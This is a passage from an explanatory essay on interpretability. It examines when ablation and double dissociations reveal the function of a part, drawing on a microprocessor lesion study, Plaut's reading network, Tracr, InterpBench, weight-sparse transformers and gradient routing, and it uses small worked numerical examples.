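By the usual reasoning, some of the 186 transistors would be "Donkey Kong transistors" and others "Space Invaders transistors", and one of each would make a perfect double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors implement simple functions that any program can use, such as adding binary digits. If only one of these games needs a particular transistor, that game uses it for something the other two don't happen to do before their first frame.

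The number of apparently specific transistors depends heavily on how many games are tested. With only two of the three games, an experimenter would find, on average, about 257 transistors that stop one game but not the other. Testing the third game as well would leave about 124 of them, roughly half, and a fourth game would probably reduce the number further.

How Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors also matters. They forced each one on, which is a replacement value like any other. Suppose a transistor controls the carry signal in a small adder, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column overflows. Suppose also that one game computes 1 + 2, which needs no carry in binary (01 + 10 = 11), and another computes 1 + 1, which needs one (01 + 01 = 10).

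| Carry signal | First game: 1 + 2 | Second game: 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 2 |
| Always 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Always 0 | 3 | 0 |

The transistor computes carries in both games, but it seems specific to the first if the damage fixes the signal at 1, and to the second if the damage fixes it at 0.

Recording from the transistors revealed their function no better than removing them did. Some were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five examples they show have no direct role in setting that brightness.

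"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation at every step. For example, an experimenter could compare a program that only adds numbers with one that only copies them. Transistors whose destruction stops the first program but not the second would mostly belong to the adder. With the same lesions on the same chip, it would then be roughly right to infer a transistor's function from the program that fails without it.

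### Concrete and abstract words in one network

After brain damage, some people read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract ones such as "justice". Plaut and Shallice (1993) note in *Deep dyslexia* that researchers had observed the reverse in only one patient, known as CAV. The two patterns form a double dissociation, which suggests that the brain has separate systems for concrete and abstract words.

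In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined the same pattern in an artificial network that has no such systems. The network takes a word's letters as input, computes its meaning, and produces its pronunciation from the meaning. Each meaning is a pattern over a set of semantic features, and all words share the same units. Connections from the letters provide a rough version of the meaning. A group of "cleanup" units then receives this pattern and sends back signals that move it towards the meaning of a known word.

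Damaging connections on the pathway from the letters mostly impaired abstract words, while damaging connections to the cleanup units mostly impaired concrete ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words have more semantic features in this model, so they make better use of the feedback and depend less on the letters. If the letters leave out one feature of "table", its many other features help restore it, whereas an abstract word has few features that can help.

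In this invented example, a word needs total support of at least 7.5 to be read correctly. The first number in each sum is the support from the letters, and the second is the support from cleanup.

| | Concrete word | Abstract word |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 + 6 = 10, correct | 7 + 3 = 10, correct |
| Support from letters halved | 2 + 6 = 8, correct | 3.5 + 3 = 6.5, wrong |
| Support from cleanup halved | 4 + 3 = 7, wrong | 7 + 1.5 = 8.5, correct |

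Both pathways help process both kinds of word, but the two kinds rely on them to different degrees, which produces the crossed pattern.

The lesions do show that the letter pathway and the cleanup pathway contribute differently, so a defender of double dissociations could reasonably argue that they correctly revealed two separable parts of the network. The mistake is to call these the abstract part and the concrete part. But this defence doesn't explain why equally severe random damage to the *same* pathway sometimes impaired abstract words more and sometimes concrete words more. An experimenter who picked one lesion of each kind would have a double dissociation within a single pathway.

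*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that the apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism were just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose that after random damage, the difference in accuracy between two tasks is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Among 1,000 lesions, about 23 will leave accuracy more than 10 points higher on the first task, and about 23 will leave it that much higher on the second.

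The differences might remain if these lesions were tested again on new words. The missing connections may really matter more for one kind of word because of how training happened to arrange the weights. The experimenter should report the number of lesions tried, along with either the whole distribution of effects or the average effect at each site. The same applies to anyone who ablates thousands of neurons in a language model and describes the two that give the best crossed pattern.

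### Transformers built to contain an algorithm

Ablation gives misleading results in the chip and the reading network, but researchers have also built systems in which it ought to work. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Experimenters know which component carries out each step, so they can check whether a method of analysis finds the right components. According to the paper, compiled models are less realistic than trained ones, and nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

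*InterpBench* (2024) makes the test more realistic by training transformers to implement known circuits, mostly ones generated with Tracr. During training, the researchers swap activations between inputs and require the output to change as it would if each chosen component carried its intended variable. They also train the components outside the circuit to have no effect on the output. An earlier method without this requirement failed to produce models that implement the circuits correctly.

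The benchmark contains 86 such models. A method called ACDC identified their true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing did. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those that make a difference, whereas subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. ACDC's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of EAP-IG, the attribution method that Li and Subramani used. Interventions can therefore recover a known circuit, but some intervention methods do this much better than others.

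This tests whether ablation finds the parts that a task needs. It can't test a dissociation, because each model implements only one algorithm and so has no task B. The models also lack the main sources of trouble described earlier, since training removes the influence of everything outside the circuit. *InterpBench* describes itself as a worst-case analysis because a method that fails on these models will also fail on large ones, though a method that succeeds on these could still fail on large ones.

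### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to get separable circuits from ordinary training, without choosing the algorithms in advance. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many computations.

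They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. One is whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they used the following procedure:

1. Give every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a place where a block reads from or writes to one number in the residual stream.
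2. Fix the activation of every switched-off node at its average over the training data.
3. Use gradient descent to search for the switches that keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible.
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the loss is 0.15, which means that the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

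Each circuit is sufficient for its task, because the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average. Each is also necessary, because fixing only the circuit's few nodes at their averages severely impairs the task. These results don't establish a dissociation, which also requires that the model can still perform other tasks after the circuit is removed. Some of the nodes in the circuit for quotation marks have other roles elsewhere in the training data.

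The best evidence that Gao and colleagues understood one of their circuits came from predicting the model's mistakes, not from ablation. For a task about closing nested lists, they found that one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and that a later head makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is above the threshold, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with no nodes removed. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment produced the opposite mistake, as expected from the circuit. This supports premise 5 better than a loss after ablation does, because finding a component that merely enabled the task would not let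 researchers predict which new inputs the model gets wrong.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the approach ever to produce a frontier model.

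### Can pruning invent a circuit?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 post, repeats the experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and results on the third were less consistent. But the post gives reasons to doubt that the circuits show how the models work.

One check involved pruning a model for a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the correct next word was "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of these right. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. It's somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit. But no model learns this task from stories, so the search must have assembled the circuit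 from parts that do other things.

Another check used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in the sentences used for pruning always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender, and the full model still got 81% of those sentences right. Of 100 searches from different starting points, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences. In those runs, removing most of the network left a circuit that performed the task by a rule the full network doesn't use.

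Some nodes also changed roles. One was active for male names in the full model, but in the pruned model it was active for female names, with the opposite sign. This directly contradicts premise 3, because the remaining parts did not keep working as they had before.

These results don't refute those of Gao and colleagues. The post replaced activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than averages did, but its author thinks averages might have given more faithful ones. Normalisation may also have contributed to the problem by amplifying whatever was left after a removal, as described earlier. Preventing this made the circuits much larger but didn't consistently make them generalise better.

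The post shows that small size and low loss aren't enough to establish that a circuit is faithful, even in a network with sparse connections. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition recommends a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which parts outside the circuit to remove so as to do the most damage, instead of all of them being removed at once. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever parts are removed, while a circuit that works only because the effects of several removals cancel out should fail for some choices.

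### Confining an ability during training

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to control where a network learns something. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. With gradient routing, the experimenter labels some of the data and lets it change only the weights in a chosen region, though the whole network still processes that data.

A small example shows how routing affects ablation. A network has two parts, and its output on each of two tasks is the sum of their contributions. The correct output is 1 on both tasks, and both parts start by contributing 0. In ordinary training, the parts receive the same updates, so each ends up contributing 0.5 on each task. With routing, only part 1 learns from task A and only part 2 from task B.

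| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Either network, intact | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary network, part 1 removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Routed network, part 1 removed | 0 | 1 |

Before ablation, the networks behave identically, so an experimenter could not tell them apart by testing their behaviour at that stage. Only the routed network shows a dissociation when ablated.

Routing controls where learning happens, but not entirely where the ability ends up. Suppose text labelled as French updates only one region. The other regions can still learn some French from unlabelled quotations in English text, and what they learn about English grammar will help with French too. Removing the French region might then greatly lower performance on French, even though much of what the model needs for French remains in the others.

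Retraining can detect knowledge of French that remains after a region is removed. The experimenter trains the rest of the model on a little French and gives the same training to a model that had never been trained on French. If the first model improves much faster, the removed region didn't contain everything it had learned about French. Without the comparison, the improvement might come only from the new examples.

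### Why ablation works in some systems and not others

Sparse connections alone don't explain the difference. A transistor has only three terminals, and the chip is divided into clear modules, yet the lesions made some transistors look specific to particular games. Sparse connections limit how far damage can spread and make the pathway easier to trace, but the experimenter can still misidentify what a part does.

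Whether functions share parts matters more. Of the 1,946 transistors needed for at least one game, 80% were needed for all three, and in Plaut's network every word used both pathways. By contrast, training gives each function its own parts in the InterpBench models and the routed example. Weight sparsity encourages this separation but doesn't guarantee it. Gao and colleagues say that concepts in their more complex circuits are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

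The tests also have to match what the parts do. "Running Donkey Kong" and "reading abstract words" describe behavior that an observer sees from outside, and neither corresponds to any part of the system that performs it. In a compiled transformer, the experimenter tests the algorithm that the designer put there. The test also matches the part in a parable from *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, where a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and finds that those with no picture all have damage to the video card. She is right that the card is necessary for the picture, because the card is a separate part and her test fits its job, but she still doesn't know how the card works.

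Ordinary language models have these properties only to a limited extent. Their connections are dense. One MLP neuron in GPT-2 Small has 1,536 weights, 768 for reading from the residual stream and 768 for writing to it, whereas the four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections between them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of dense models, where the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

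Evidence on whether tasks share neurons is mixed. Arora and colleagues needed only a few hundred neurons to account for subject-verb agreement, but Li and Subramani found that removing one task's neurons from Gemma 2 2B damaged several other tasks. Hand-built networks with circuits in superposition, whose workings are known, show that functions can be separable even when deleting whole neurons can't remove one without damaging others.

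Matching the tests to the parts is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody has a list of a language model's real subroutines. "Addition" or "social reasoning" might be one of them or, like Donkey Kong, a behavior that depends on many of them. Experimenters can improve their guesses as Gao and colleagues did with brackets, by proposing a mechanism, working out which unusual inputs should break it, and trying those inputs on the intact model.

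### Are these systems too different from language models?

We may learn little about language models from a microprocessor, because engineers designed it, its signals are binary, and it has almost no redundancy. Disabling any one of 44% of its transistors stopped all three games, whereas a language model usually performs almost as well after losing one neuron. Plaut's network did learn from examples, but it was tiny, and its modellers decided how many semantic features each kind of word would have.

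Jonas and Kording face the same objection about brains. They agree that one should be cautious about generalising from processors, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. They ask why anyone should trust a method on a brain if it can't make sense of a much simpler chip that the experimenter can observe completely.

Systems whose workings are known, such as microprocessors, can serve as counterexamples even if they don't resemble language models. If selective loss by itself showed that a part has a dedicated function, it would do so in a microprocessor too. It doesn't, so the inference needs further premises, and anyone who applies it to a language model has to show that those premises hold there.

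The objection is right that the chip doesn't show that apparently specialised neurons in language models are nearly always misleading. Training might produce units that fit recognisable tasks better than transistors do, as the group of neurons that responds to "an" suggests. Redundancy also changes which mistakes are likely, because backups make it easier to overlook a component that the task uses. Estimates of how often ablation misleads in language models have to come from studying those models, and the German neuron shows that it does mislead in some cases.

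The same objection applies to the successes, because compiled transformers and weight-sparse models also differ from ordinary language models, in ways that make ablation easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues have some early evidence that their findings carry over. They trained a sparse model to match the computations of a small, already trained dense model, along with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The same procedure worked less well for a signal about whether a line of code should end in a colon.
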